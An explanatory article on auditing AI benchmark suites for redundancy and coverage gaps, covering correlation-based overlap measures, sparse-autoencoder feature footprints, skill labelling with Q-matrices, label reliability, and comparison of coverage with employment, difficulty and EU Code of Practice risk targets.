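The paper isn't entirely clear about which matrix it decomposes. A figure caption links the 1.7 to the correlation matrix, but the definition only subtracts each benchmark's average and doesn't divide by its standard deviation. This produces the covariance matrix, in which benchmarks with a wider spread of scores have more weight. Two uncorrelated benchmarks with standard deviations of 20 and 5 points would have a ratio of 2 on the correlation matrix but only 1.12 on the covariance matrix.

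The same issue affects *BenchScope*'s test of which benchmarks matter. Removing IFEval changed the ratio by 0.30, while removing MMLU-Pro changed it by less than 0.02. *BenchScope* calls IFEval irreplaceable because it correlates least with the others, but a wide spread of scores could contribute to the same result. An auditor can avoid this ambiguity by standardising each benchmark's scores first. Converting scores to pass or fail also changes the ratio. The leaderboard's ratio rose from 1.66 to 2.65 with a pass mark of 30%, and to 2.96 with a pass mark of 40%.

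*BenchScope* then tested 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks. The leading model changed in 38% of them. It changed in 12% when the weights were close to equal and in 63% when they were very uneven.

The leader changes with the weights because the benchmarks rank the top models differently. The model that leads under equal weights is only 441st on MATH. The paper attributes this instability to redundancy, but redundancy alone would make the leader more stable. If all six benchmarks ranked the models identically, no set of weights could change the leader.

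Overlap instead affects the ranking through the weights. When *BenchScope* removed MMLU-Pro, the leader fell to fourth and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places, even though BBH ranks models much as MMLU-Pro does. Dropping a redundant benchmark therefore also changes the weights, as merging columns did in the physical-AI audit.

### Allow for general ability

Differences in models' overall ability inflate correlations between benchmarks, just as they do between items. In the data that Zeng and Papailiopoulos completed with BenchPress, all 133 benchmarks loaded in the same direction on one main component. Models' scores on that component had a correlation of 0.89 with their average standardised scores.

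They also tried predicting scores on a benchmark after hiding the scores from every other benchmark in its category, such as the other mathematics tests. Hiding them made no detectable difference to the error, so the predictions seem to rely mostly on ability that extends across subjects.

General ability alone could explain all the correlations in the example of six benchmarks. If each has a correlation of 0.84 with general ability and they share nothing else, any two will correlate at 0.84², or about 0.7. The partial correlation removes this effect:

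r_ij·g = (r_ij − r_ig r_jg) / √((1 − r_ig²)(1 − r_jg²)),

where g is general ability. Here the top line is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, so nothing remains.

General ability (g) is hard to measure. *Qwen-Scope* used MMLU scores, but a single benchmark is an imperfect measure. Suppose the six benchmarks all correlate at 0.7 with one another and with MMLU. The partial correlation between any two of them, controlling for MMLU, is then (0.7 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = 0.41 instead of zero. Controlling for the average of the other four benchmarks in the suite would reduce it to 0.18. Controlling for MMLU can also remove too much of the overlap, since MMLU tests knowledge that two other knowledge benchmarks may share.

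When only a few models are compared, differences in their general ability can make almost any two benchmarks look alike. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a correlation of 0.99 between GDPval, which tests professional work, and WideSearch, which tests gathering information from the web. They warn against treating this as a real relationship because only five models, all of them frontier models, had scores on both, and the strongest model overall tends to come first on either benchmark. A rank correlation from five models is also very coarse. If two rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring models, the correlation is still 0.9.

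The choice of models can reverse the sign of the correlation between two benchmarks. *BenchScope* found a correlation of about 0.5 between MATH and MuSR across all 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but −0.64 in a subset of 188 models with more detailed results. The paper attributes most of the reversal to a different mix of model sizes, but the correlation within the subset was still −0.63 after adjusting for size. Differences in how the models were selected or trained may explain the rest.

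Question format is another source of correlation. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models on 89 benchmarks and found that nearly all the correlations between benchmarks were high. The highest correlations reflected question format and benchmark family more than the skill tested. For example, model rankings on MMLU's history questions were closer to those on its chemistry questions than to those on another history benchmark.

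As an alternative, Wu and colleagues measured how well each model predicts words in ordinary web text. For each benchmark, they selected the words for which a model's success at prediction best indicated its benchmark score, then compared the selections. Most overlaps were much lower by this measure (0.21 between mathematics and logic, for example), and format and family no longer made a significant difference.

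Overlap would also be low if the selected words were mostly noise, which is a serious risk when choosing from billions of words to explain 32 scores. Wu and colleagues report that their method works on models left out of the selection, but their overlaps need more support than an ordinary correlation would.

### Compare the features that benchmarks activate

*Qwen-Scope* compares benchmarks without scoring any answers. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. The model reads each question, and the method records which features are active at the last token. The benchmark's footprint, F, is the set of features recorded for at least one question.

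The share of benchmark A's footprint that benchmark B covers is

overlap(A, B) = |F(A) ∩ F(B)| / |F(A)|.

MATH covers 63% of the footprint of the school-level GSM8K, while GSM8K covers only 10% of MATH's. This may be because competition mathematics includes most of what school mathematics requires. But MATH's footprint is also about six times as large (63% / 10%), and a larger footprint will cover more of any other benchmark by chance.

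*Qwen-Scope* suggests that a suite with MATH could drop GSM8K with little loss, but 37% of GSM8K's features are missing from MATH. The footprint also ignores how often each feature appears. One geometry question among a thousand algebra questions adds its features to the footprint, so two benchmarks could appear to cover the same skills even if one of them barely tests some.

To check the method against models' results, *Qwen-Scope* first looked within benchmarks. It drew random subsets of each benchmark's items and measured cₙ, the average share of the footprint that n items cover. Its redundancy score for a benchmark with N items is

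(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / |F|,

which is high if a few items already activate most of the features and if the footprint is small for the number of items. Across 17 benchmarks, this had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with redundancy based on the results of 26 partly trained models.

The results-based measure is the area under the random-subset curve, so the 0.85 figure reflects surplus items rather than duplicates. Benchmark size may explain some of the agreement between the two measures, because both tend to rise with the number of items. Size can't explain all of it, because GSM8K, with 1,319 items, scores as more redundant than MMLU-Redux, with 3,000.

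The evidence for comparing different benchmarks is more limited. *Qwen-Scope* divided the number of features two benchmarks shared by the smaller of their footprints, so the order of the benchmarks didn't matter. Across 28 pairs, this overlap had a correlation of 0.68 with the similarity of models' scores. The correlation rose to 0.76 after *Qwen-Scope* adjusted the score correlations for MMLU.

One would expect this rise if general ability had been hiding a real relationship. But the 28 pairs come from only eight benchmarks, too few to be confident about a difference of 0.08. Feature overlap is an easy way to find pairs worth checking, particularly before anyone has run models on the benchmarks, but it isn't yet good enough to justify removing a benchmark.

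### Report which models produced the figure

An overlap figure is hard to interpret without a description of the models behind it. These details differ greatly between the main studies.

| Study | Models | Range of ability | Benchmarks | Missing scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BenchScope* (leaderboard) | 4,576 | Public models of many sizes | 6 | Under 5% |
| Shi and colleagues | 8, each with two harnesses | GPT-5-nano to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54 | None |
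| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 1-billion-parameter models to GPT-5.5 | 133 | 76.7% |

A report should name the models, or at least the families, because ten versions of one model don't provide ten independent comparisons. The number of models also limits the participation ratio. *BenchScope* gives a baseline for T benchmarks and N models with completely unrelated scores,

PR ≈ TN / (T + N).

If 54 benchmarks were uncorrelated, having only 16 rows would lower their expected participation ratio from 54 to about 12. Shi and colleagues report that the largest component explains 67.1% of the variance in their matrix and the next explains 10.1%, which implies a ratio of about 2.1. This is far below 12, so the small number of rows doesn't fully explain the overlap.

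The overlap between benchmarks depends on the range of ability among the models tested, so the figure for all models can differ from the figure for those a user is choosing between. *BenchScope* sorted the leaderboard's models by average score and calculated the ratio for groups of 500. It was 2.65 for the weakest group, fell to 1.40 for fairly strong models, and rose to 2.52 for the strongest. For a user choosing among that leaderboard's best models, 2.52 is more relevant than the overall figure of 1.66.

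Missing scores need the most explanation because they are rarely missing at random. Developers tend to report scores on popular benchmarks, and newer models often have scores on different benchmarks than older models do. If an auditor correlates each pair of benchmarks using only the models with scores on both, each correlation may describe a different group of models.

Filling in missing scores creates other problems. *BenchScope* uses the model's own average, so a model that averages 60% would get 60% even on a benchmark where similar models score 10%. This matters little if under 5% of the scores are missing, but it could determine the result if most are. Filling in scores with BenchPress and then counting dimensions would be circular, because BenchPress assumes that a few numbers describe each model.

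Using only complete blocks of the matrix avoids having to fill in missing scores, but the blocks can be very small. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found one with 13 benchmarks and six models, and another with four benchmarks and 42 models. Two components explained more than 90% of the variance in every block they tried. But a block can show at most five dimensions with six models and at most four with four benchmarks, so these results are little evidence of how many dimensions all 133 benchmarks have.

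## Label the capabilities that each item requires

Models' results can show that two benchmarks overlap, but not that both miss an important skill. To find such gaps, the auditor has to list capabilities and label each item with the ones it requires. Both steps take judgement, and mistakes in either can create false gaps or hide real ones.

### Where the list comes from

Experts have already written lists of capabilities for some subjects. The Common Core State Standards, for example, list several hundred things that American schools should teach in mathematics. These lists are clear and easy to defend, but they exist only for subjects where someone has needed one.

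A language model can list the skills that test items require, in any subject, by reading the items. Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLEVAL*, had a model do this for five benchmarks, then grouped its answers into 100 skills. Such a list is useful for comparing those benchmarks, but it can't reveal a skill that all of them miss, because it includes only skills that at least one item requires.

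Psychology provides lists of capabilities that don't depend on existing benchmarks. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) started from textbooks on human cognition and searched 50 years of research to refine the definitions. Their list has 14 domains, such as memory and moral reasoning, divided into 91 subskills. They left out abilities with no counterpart in a language model's behaviour, such as fine motor control. A list based on people can also omit capabilities that matter mainly for AI, such as self-replication.

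Tolan and colleagues applied one list of abilities to both AI benchmarks and job tasks from worker surveys and occupational databases, which lets an auditor see which abilities a job requires but a benchmark leaves out. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) adapted this list in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*.

The list of capabilities can also come from a model's internal features, as in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*. This method produces tens of thousands of concepts without anyone choosing them, though many have little to do with skill.

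For finding gaps, it is safest to start with a list from outside the suite and use a language model only to suggest additions.

### Record the labels in a Q-matrix

Cognitive diagnosis is a branch of educational testing that estimates which skills a person has mastered. It records labels in a Q-matrix, a table with one row per item and one column per skill, with 1 where the item requires the skill. Here is an invented example:

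| Item | Arithmetic | Mechanics | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What is 17 × 24? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. A stone leaves the ground straight up at 20 m/s. How high does it rise? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. In a vacuum, does a heavier stone fall faster? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Everyone who threw a stone was at the lake. Ann was not at the lake. Did she throw one? | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Items 2, 3 and 4 are all about stones, but item 4 requires no mechanics. A labeller therefore has to classify each item by what a model must do to answer it correctly rather than by its topic.

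Item 2 requires both arithmetic and mechanics. If the labeller could give it only one label and chose mechanics, arithmetic would seem to have one item instead of two. But when items can have several labels, the column totals add up to five for four items. The auditor can count item 2 fully towards both skills or half towards each, and should use the same rule when setting the target shares.

It also helps to record whether a skill is central to an item or merely necessary. Fang and colleagues made a similar distinction when they labelled 15,934 research papers about language models. Perception was a main subject of 1,954 papers and a supporting one in another 4,546, so counting both equally would have more than tripled its total. A text benchmark's count for reading would be inflated in the same way, since almost every item requires it.

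A list of skills that is too coarse can hide gaps. In the same survey, Fang and colleagues found that of the 722 papers that directly studied attention, 99.3% studied selective attention and only 9.0% studied orienting attention, the ability to shift focus to something new. A very fine list leaves few items under each skill, which makes scores imprecise. With ten independent items and a true accuracy of 50%, a model's score on a skill has a standard error of 16 percentage points. An auditor who groups subskills under broader domains can look for gaps among the subskills and compare models by domain.

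### SkillEval's 100 skills

Arda and colleagues applied their method, SkillEval, to 9,523 items from MATH, BBH, GPQA, MuSR and IFEval. They prompted GPT-4o-mini to list the skills each item requires and to avoid general labels such as "problem solving". It listed an average of 2.9 skills per item, using 13,276 different phrases in all. They then computed an embedding for each phrase and repeatedly merged the most similar groups until 100 remained.

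When each item was assigned only to its main skill, 43% of the 100 skill groups had fewer than ten items. Assigning each item to every skill it requires lowered this to 36%, which still left very little evidence about more than a third of the skills.

To estimate how well each of 3,811 models had mastered each skill, they fitted a neural network to the models' results. The predicted probability that model i answers item j correctly is

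Pᵢⱼ = σ( f( αⱼ(θᵢ − dⱼ) ⊙ qⱼ ) ).

Here θᵢ gives the model's mastery of each skill on a scale from 0 to 1, dⱼ gives the item's difficulty on each skill, and αⱼ is the item's discrimination. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Multiplying by qⱼ, the item's row of the Q-matrix, removes every skill that the item doesn't require. The network f combines the rest, and σ converts the result into a probability. The weights in f can't be negative, so greater mastery never lowers the predicted probability.

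The skill estimates are stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between training runs, and they correlate at 0.73 with models' accuracy on new items for the same skill. But much of the correlation with accuracy reflects general ability, and it fell to 0.35 after an adjustment for each model's overall accuracy. Adjusting for accuracy on the benchmarks' 38 existing subtasks reduced it to 0.02. The skill profiles are easier to read than subtask scores, but there is little evidence that they provide additional information.

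Some of the labels are also doubtful. One group of 451 items is called "Quadratic Formula", but one of its items asks for the greatest value of (a + b)/a when a and b lie in given ranges, which doesn't require the formula. The largest group that Arda and colleagues describe, "Truthfulness of Nested Statements", contains 1,880 items, a fifth of the total. Its logic puzzles about liars fit the name, but it also includes questions about cause and effect.

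This matters for the finding that BBH covers 82% of the skills in MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. Arda and colleagues count a skill as covered if a benchmark has at least one item with that label, so one wrong label is enough to make a skill count as covered. IFEval also covers 82% of MuSR's skills, although it mainly tests whether models follow instructions such as word limits. IFEval's requests mention many subjects, and the labeller had to name a subject in every skill, which may explain why its 500 or so items cover 62 skills while BBH's 5,761 cover 42.

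A further experiment suggests that the shared labels are weak evidence of shared skills. Arda and colleagues trained the network without MuSR or IFEval, then used it to choose a model for each MuSR question. The chosen models got 47.0% right, compared with 46.7% for always using the strongest single model. If training on BBH had taught the network about most of MuSR's skills, one would expect a larger advantage. The 82% figure is a reason to compare the two benchmarks more closely, but not to drop MuSR.

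### Concepts from inside a model

*Uncovering Competency Gaps* labels items from a model's internal activity instead of asking anyone what each item requires. Like *Qwen-Scope*, it uses sparse autoencoders to break this activity into features. An autoencoder learns the features by reconstructing the activity, with a penalty for using many features at once. Another language model then names each feature's concept from the texts that activate it most strongly. The main analysis used a dictionary of about 65,000 features for Llama 3.1 8B.

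To measure how well benchmark b covers concept c, the method averages the concept's activation over the words of each item, adds up the results and divides by the average total for all concepts:

coverage(b, c) = (total activation of c in b) / (average total activation of a concept in b).

A value of 1 means average coverage. A suite's score is the mean over its benchmarks. The benchmarks here were ten sets of questions on facts, mathematics, reasoning, ethics and bias.

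One of the ten best-covered concepts was English Premier League football, especially the Manchester teams. Football knowledge is unlikely to be among the skills these benchmarks test most. A feature can be active because an item mentions a footballer, even if the question is about arithmetic or grammar. The feature may also respond to something broader than its name suggests. Another top concept was the start of a new conversation, whose feature is probably active because every item starts one.

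The formula adds to the problem because it compares each concept with other concepts, not with its own usual level. A feature that is strongly active in most text will seem well covered in any benchmark. Dividing each feature's activation by its average in ordinary text would help.

The gaps should be interpreted with similar caution. The analysis found 314 concepts missing from the whole suite, including the assistant explaining why it needs more information. But the method measures activation on the questions, where a feature for something an assistant does in its replies may rarely activate. When *Uncovering Competency Gaps* repeated the analysis with the features of a DeepSeek model, the missing concepts included "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry", even though two of the ten benchmarks test mathematics. Results from different autoencoders matched only in broad themes.

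The method can still suggest gaps that an auditor can check in other ways. For example, it found little coverage of compilers and computer security in SWE-bench, and none of its 12 repositories is a compiler or security project. But the method can't find a concept that the model lacks, which may be the kind of weakness a benchmark should test.

### Rate how much of each skill an item demands

A category label such as "deduction" doesn't distinguish a simple syllogism from a very hard logic puzzle. Zhou and colleagues instead rate each item from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities, five for areas of knowledge, and two for how unusual the item is and how long it takes. A 0 means the item doesn't require the ability. For example, a question about where a character in a story will look for an object that was moved in their absence might rate 4 for understanding other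 minds and 0 for working with quantities.

Separate scales help distinguish items that require an advanced skill from items that are hard for other reasons. A question with ten simple additions is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, but it doesn't require more advanced arithmetic, so it gets a higher rating for length and the same rating for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

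Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the abilities required by 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. It gave most items a 0 for understanding other minds and for spatial reasoning, so the collection barely tests either. The ratings also revealed problems that category labels would not show. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time covered a narrow range of difficulty. A civil service exam described as a test of logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other abilities.

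The levels also give a measure of ability that depends less on the mix of items. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, estimated from items where no other demand has a higher level. For knowledge of natural science, Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 and had an average accuracy of 62% on the items used. Repeating the hardest items 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability score at 4.3.

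### Check whether the labels are reliable

Two labellers can agree on almost every item and still disagree about a rare skill. Suppose each of them assigns a skill to 20 of 1,000 items, and they agree on only five of those 20. They disagree on 30 items in total, so their raw agreement is 97%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both labelled at random at the same rates. Here pₑ is 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.961, and κ is only 0.23. An auditor should therefore report kappa for each skill, along with the number of items behind it.

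Fang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.70 between two experts who labelled 50 papers. This is respectable, but six of the 14 domains were each a main subject of fewer than 2% of papers, so the sample probably included very few examples of each. The kappa also doesn't measure how well the experts agreed with the language models that voted on the final labels.

For the demand scales, five people's ratings had an average agreement of 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect. The index compares the spread of their ratings with the spread of random ones, so it can be high simply because most items get a 0. Agreement also doesn't rule out shared mistakes. The supplement to the *Nature* version of *General Scales* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) lists a question about a celebrity who can't stop gossip by either speaking or staying silent. Its rating for understanding other minds was 5 in both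 the human consensus and GPT-4o's ratings. Yet the question asks only what follows from the statement, and GPT-4o answered it correctly, so the topic may have misled both the people and GPT-4o when they rated it.

Labellers shouldn't see the benchmark's name, the models' results or anyone else's labels. Arda and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the benchmark and subtask names, which may be one reason the skill profiles contain so little beyond the subtask scores. Their human check also showed the existing labels to three annotators, who judged whether each question required the proposed skill. The annotators accepted 83.6% of 780 labels, with a kappa of about 0.72, but this procedure couldn't reveal skills that GPT-4o-mini had missed. Asking people to label a sample from scratch would test for both wrong and missing labels.

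It is less clear whether labellers should see the solution. When Arda and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini worked solutions, the wording of its labels overlapped by only 0.37 with that of the labels it produced without solutions, compared with 0.73 between two runs without solutions. Another model, which compared the two sets of labels without being told which were which, had no overall preference, though it tended to prefer labels made with solutions for GPQA and without them for MATH.

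The auditor should also repeat the labelling with a different model. When Zhou and colleagues did this, average agreement with the human consensus was 0.86 for GPT-4o, 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.74 for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 therefore makes little difference on average, although the gap can be larger on individual scales.

The choice of skill list is harder to test, because predictive accuracy doesn't identify the best list. SkillEval's predictions on new items were almost equally accurate with anything from 50 to 500 skills. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, predictions from the full set of scales ranked an item that a model passed above one that it failed about 84% of the time, compared with 66% for Bloom's taxonomy, a list of six levels of learning used in education. But six of their measures did as well as the full set, and those six don't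 include spatial reasoning or understanding other minds. An auditor who kept only the best predictors would therefore miss two of the largest gaps. It is better to relabel a sample with a shorter and a longer list, and report only the gaps that appear with both.

### Small errors can swamp a rare skill

Suppose that 900 of a suite's 1,000 items require a common skill and ten require a rare one. The labeller labels all ten rare items correctly but wrongly assigns 5% of the common items to the rare skill. The rare skill then appears to have 55 items instead of ten, and 45 of them (82%) are mislabelled.

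Scores suffer as well. If a model gets 90% of the common items right and 20% of the rare ones, its score on the items labelled as rare will be

(45 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.2) / 55 = 77%.

A serious weakness then looks like a minor one. Subtracting the expected number of errors doesn't solve the problem, because if the auditor knows only that the error rate is between 4% and 6%, the true number of rare items could be from 1 to 19.

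The practical solution is to read every item with the rare label, which here means only 55 items. This removes the mislabelled items but doesn't find rare items that the labeller missed. If five rare items were hidden among about 950 others, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them more than half the time. Searching for items whose embeddings are close to those of the confirmed rare items is more likely to find them.

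## Compare coverage with what the suite is meant to measure

Once the items have labels, the auditor can count how many require each capability. The auditor has to choose a target distribution before judging whether those counts are unbalanced.

### Equal shares are also a choice

Giving every capability an equal share doesn't avoid this decision, because each skill's share then depends on how finely the list divides the skills. In the invented suite from the first section, model X scores 80%, 60% and 20% on skills A, B and C, and model Y scores 70%, 70% and 60%. With equal weights, Y leads by 13.3 points. Suppose the list instead divided A into six subskills, and each model's score on every subskill matched its score on A. Equal weights would then give A six-eighths of the total, and X would lead by 1.25 points, although neither the models nor the items had changed.

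Equal shares can also be hard to justify. Reasoning was a main subject of 21.3% of the papers that Fang and colleagues mapped, while several of their 14 domains had less than 2%. Few people would say that cultural competence deserves as much research as reasoning. Equal shares across domains could also hide gaps within them. In 10 of the 14 domains, a single subskill appeared in at least 90% of the papers.

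### Measure the distance from the target

Let pᵢ be the share of items on capability i and qᵢ its target share. Two common measures convert the shares into an effective number of categories:

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) and 1 / Σ pᵢ².

The first is the exponential of the entropy, and the second is the inverse Simpson index. With k capabilities, both equal k if the shares are equal and 1 if one capability has all the items. For shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, they are exp(0.802) = 2.23 and 1/(0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 1.85. The inverse Simpson index is lower because squaring the shares gives the largest share more weight.

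Neither formula includes the target. The total variation distance does:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

This is the share of the weight that would have to move to reach the target. If the current weights are 70%, 20% and 10% and the target is equal shares, it is ½ × (0.367 + 0.133 + 0.233) = 0.367, or about 37%.

| Shares of A, B and C | Exponential of entropy | Inverse Simpson | TV from equal shares | TV from 70/20/10 |
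|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/20/10 | 2.23 | 1.85 | 37% | 0% |
| 10/20/70 | 2.23 | 1.85 | 37% | 60% |
| 53/31/16 (copies counted once) | 2.69 | 2.47 | 20% | 17% |
| Equal | 3 | 3 | 0% | 37% |

Suites with shares of 70/20/10 and 10/20/70 have the same effective number, although a suite designed for one purpose would be a poor choice for the other. The third row shows that copies account for almost half of the invented suite's distance from equal shares.

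The distance also limits how far the imbalance can shift a comparison. If dᵢ is one model's lead over another on capability i, then

|lead on the suite − lead under the target| ≤ TV × (largest dᵢ − smallest dᵢ).

X's lead over Y ranges from +10 points on A to −40 on C, so the imbalance can shift the overall lead by at most 0.367 × 50 = 18.3 points. The actual shift is 14.3 points, from a lead of 1 to a deficit of 13.3. When one model leads by about the same amount on every capability, even a large imbalance barely changes the overall lead.

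An auditor should list empty cells, which are capabilities with no items, separately. Suppose ten capabilities should each have 10% of the items. A suite with 12% on each of five capabilities and 8% on each of the other five has a distance of 10%, and so does a suite that leaves out one capability and gives its share to another. Reweighting can correct the first suite but not the second, which has no results for the missing capability.

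### Check how many items each cell has

A capability can have exactly its target share and still have too few items to compare models. The usual error bar for one model's accuracy a on n independent items is √(a(1 − a)/n), but comparing two models requires the error bar of their paired difference. If exactly one of the two models is right on a share s of the items, and the true gap is g, the variance of the difference is s − g² per item. An 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level then takes about

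n = 7.85 × (s − g²) / g²

items. For a gap of ten points, this gives:

| Items that only one model gets right | Items needed per cell | Whole suite at 70/20/10 | Whole suite at equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 150 | 1,500 | 450 |
| 30% | about 230 | 2,300 | 690 |
| 50% | about 385 | 3,850 | 1,155 |

The smallest cell determines the size of the suite, so it can make sense to give a rare skill more than its target share of items and then give each of those items less weight. If items share templates, the required item counts must be multiplied by the design effect for the difference between the models.

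The invented suite has only ten items on skill C, where Y gets six right and X gets two. Even if Y's six included both of X's, X and Y would differ on only four items, and a paired test would give p = 0.125. A 40-point gap on ten items could therefore be due to chance. But testing each of Fang and colleagues' 91 subskills with 230 items would take about 21,000 items.

### Real work as the target

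If a suite is used to make claims about work, we can compare its coverage with employment statistics. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. They used 23 job families and 41 work activities, which they call skills, from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. GPT-5 labelled each sampled task with every job family and skill it involved.

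The target for a job family is the number of people who work in it. For a skill, Wang and colleagues added up the workers in all occupations, weighting each occupation by the skill's O\*NET importance rating. They point out that the result estimates a skill's relative importance, not how many people use it.

Coverage here means the share of categories with at least one task. Together, the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the job families (13 of 23) and 85.4% of the skills (35 of 41). A benchmark's size is a poor guide to its coverage. GDPval, a set of professional assignments, covers 47.8% of the families with 220 tasks, while WebShop covers 8.7% with 12,251 online shopping tasks.

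A category counts as covered if it has just one task, so a suite can have high coverage even when its tasks are spread very unevenly across categories. Most of the benchmark effort goes to computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management, law, and architecture and engineering have 1.4%, 0.3% and 0.7% of the examples, although most of the work in all three is digital.

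Among skills, the benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers. The paper states that these two cover less than 5% of employment, though its separate figures, 3.1% and 2.4%, add up to 5.5%. Either total is close to the 4.9% that two of the 41 skills would cover if all had equal shares. The benchmarks therefore concentrate on two skills of roughly average importance by employment, at the expense of others, especially those that involve dealing with people.

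These shares depend on how Wang and colleagues counted effort. To save computation, they sampled about 300 tasks from most of the larger benchmarks, so WorkArena, with 16,833 tasks, counts about as much as a benchmark with 300 tasks. They also included only benchmarks in which an agent acts in an interactive environment. They acknowledge that ordinary question sets cover simple subtasks in many of the neglected fields.

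Wang and colleagues also tried employment multiplied by pay as a target, which gives more weight to management and less to personal care. The right target depends on the claim. A developer of office software would reasonably count only digital work, but someone who claims that agents can do most human work can't leave out physical work.

### Difficulty as the target

Total variation distance ignores order, so it treats a shift from easy to slightly harder items the same as a shift from easy to very hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, used a measure that takes account of order. They estimated each item's difficulty with a simple version of item response theory, mostly from the results of 12 models, and rescaled it so that a benchmark's easiest item is at 0 and its hardest at 1. Their mismatch measure, a form of Wasserstein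 distance, is

(1/n) Σ |zᵢ − uᵢ|,

where zᵢ is the difficulty of the i-th easiest item and uᵢ = (i − ½)/n is where that item would be if difficulties were evenly spread. It is the average distance that items would have to move. A second measure, the maximum gap, is the widest stretch of the scale with no items. If a model improves only on problems within that gap, its score may not change, however many times it takes the test.

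Of 25 benchmarks, 10 had a mismatch of at least 0.10 and 8 had a gap of at least 0.10. Sun and colleagues prove that an even spread is the safest target when nothing is known about where on the scale two models differ, because any other target could understate their average difference. They present it as a default, to be replaced when the benchmark's purpose suggests a better one.

The even spread also depends on the scale, and rescaling each benchmark separately causes two problems. A benchmark with no hard items can appear to have perfect coverage, because its own hardest item is always at 1. Adding one very hard item can also make the results look much worse. If difficulties are evenly spread from 0 to 1 and someone adds an item at 2, rescaling moves the old items into the lower half of the scale. The mismatch rises from 0 to about 0.25 and the maximum gap to 0.5, even though no items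 were removed. Putting all benchmarks on one scale, with endpoints fixed in advance, would avoid both problems.

Some of the gaps are large because the benchmark has few items. Six of the eight benchmarks with large gaps have 50 items or fewer. Thirty difficulties drawn at random from an even spread would have a maximum gap of about 0.14 on average, and the three 30-problem AIME mathematics contests have gaps of 0.12 to 0.18. HumanEval, a coding benchmark, is a clearer case of uneven coverage because its gap of 0.165 is nearly five times what chance would produce with its 164 items.

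Sun and colleagues then filled gaps with BenchFill. A language model rewrites existing items to bring their difficulty close to the middle of a gap. The method tests each new version on the 12 models to measure its difficulty, then uses the best versions as starting points for the next round. People check the final items. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 33% on average, compared with 18% for rewriting randomly chosen items the same number of times.

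To test whether filling a gap helps detect progress, they trained three models, one for each AIME contest, to improve at difficulties near a gap, and tested each model 32 times per item before and after training. On the original 30 items, average accuracy rose by 0.1, 1.0 and 0.2 points, and none of these gains was statistically significant. With one BenchFill item added, the gains were 2.4, 3.7 and 3.4 points, all significant. Adding an item from the random rewriting method did not have this effect.

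Nearly all of the extra gain comes from the new item. Judging from the averages, accuracy on it rose by about 72, 84 and 100 points. The experiment shows that one well-placed item can reveal a change that 30 others miss. Finding out whether the model improved on problems of that difficulty in general, or only on one kind of problem, would take several unrelated items in the same gap.

Spreading difficulty more evenly may also bring a benchmark's model rankings closer to those of other benchmarks. When Sun and colleagues removed items from the crowded parts of eight mathematics benchmarks, each benchmark's average rank correlation with the other seven rose from 0.890 to 0.930. Removing items at random gave 0.895. But 60% of the total rise came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, and the rankings included only 12 models.

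### Risks named by the EU as the target

Regulation can also supply a target. In July 2025, the EU published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help developers comply with its AI Act. Following the code is voluntary but creates a legal presumption that the developer meets the corresponding requirements, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Under the code, developers of covered models must assess at least four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

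This list was disputed. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes tension during the negotiations over whether to concentrate on the most extreme risks. It also notes that the four categories barely mention fundamental rights, so an audit concerned with rights would need to compare coverage with a different list.

*Bench-2-CoP* compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the code. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each question with any of 13 capabilities and nine propensities that applied, such as a tendency to make things up. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned making things up, 31.2% concerned unreliability and 17.2% concerned discriminatory bias. The percentages add up to more than 100% because a question can have several labels. The researchers then grouped the labels under the four risks.

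| Risk | Share of all questions | Largest component | Questions on the most direct capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | Making things up: 104,640 | Manipulating, persuading or deceiving: 642 |
| CBRN | 1.7% | Using capabilities harmfully: 1,857 | CBRN capabilities: 17 |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | Lawlessness: 1,353 | Offensive cyber capabilities: 31 |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | Misalignment: 813 | Evading oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and AI research: 0 |

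The 88.2% comes mostly from the grouping. A wrong answer to a factual question counts as making things up, which counts towards manipulation. Only 0.3% of the questions are directly about manipulating, persuading or deceiving people, so direct coverage is below 1% for all four risks.

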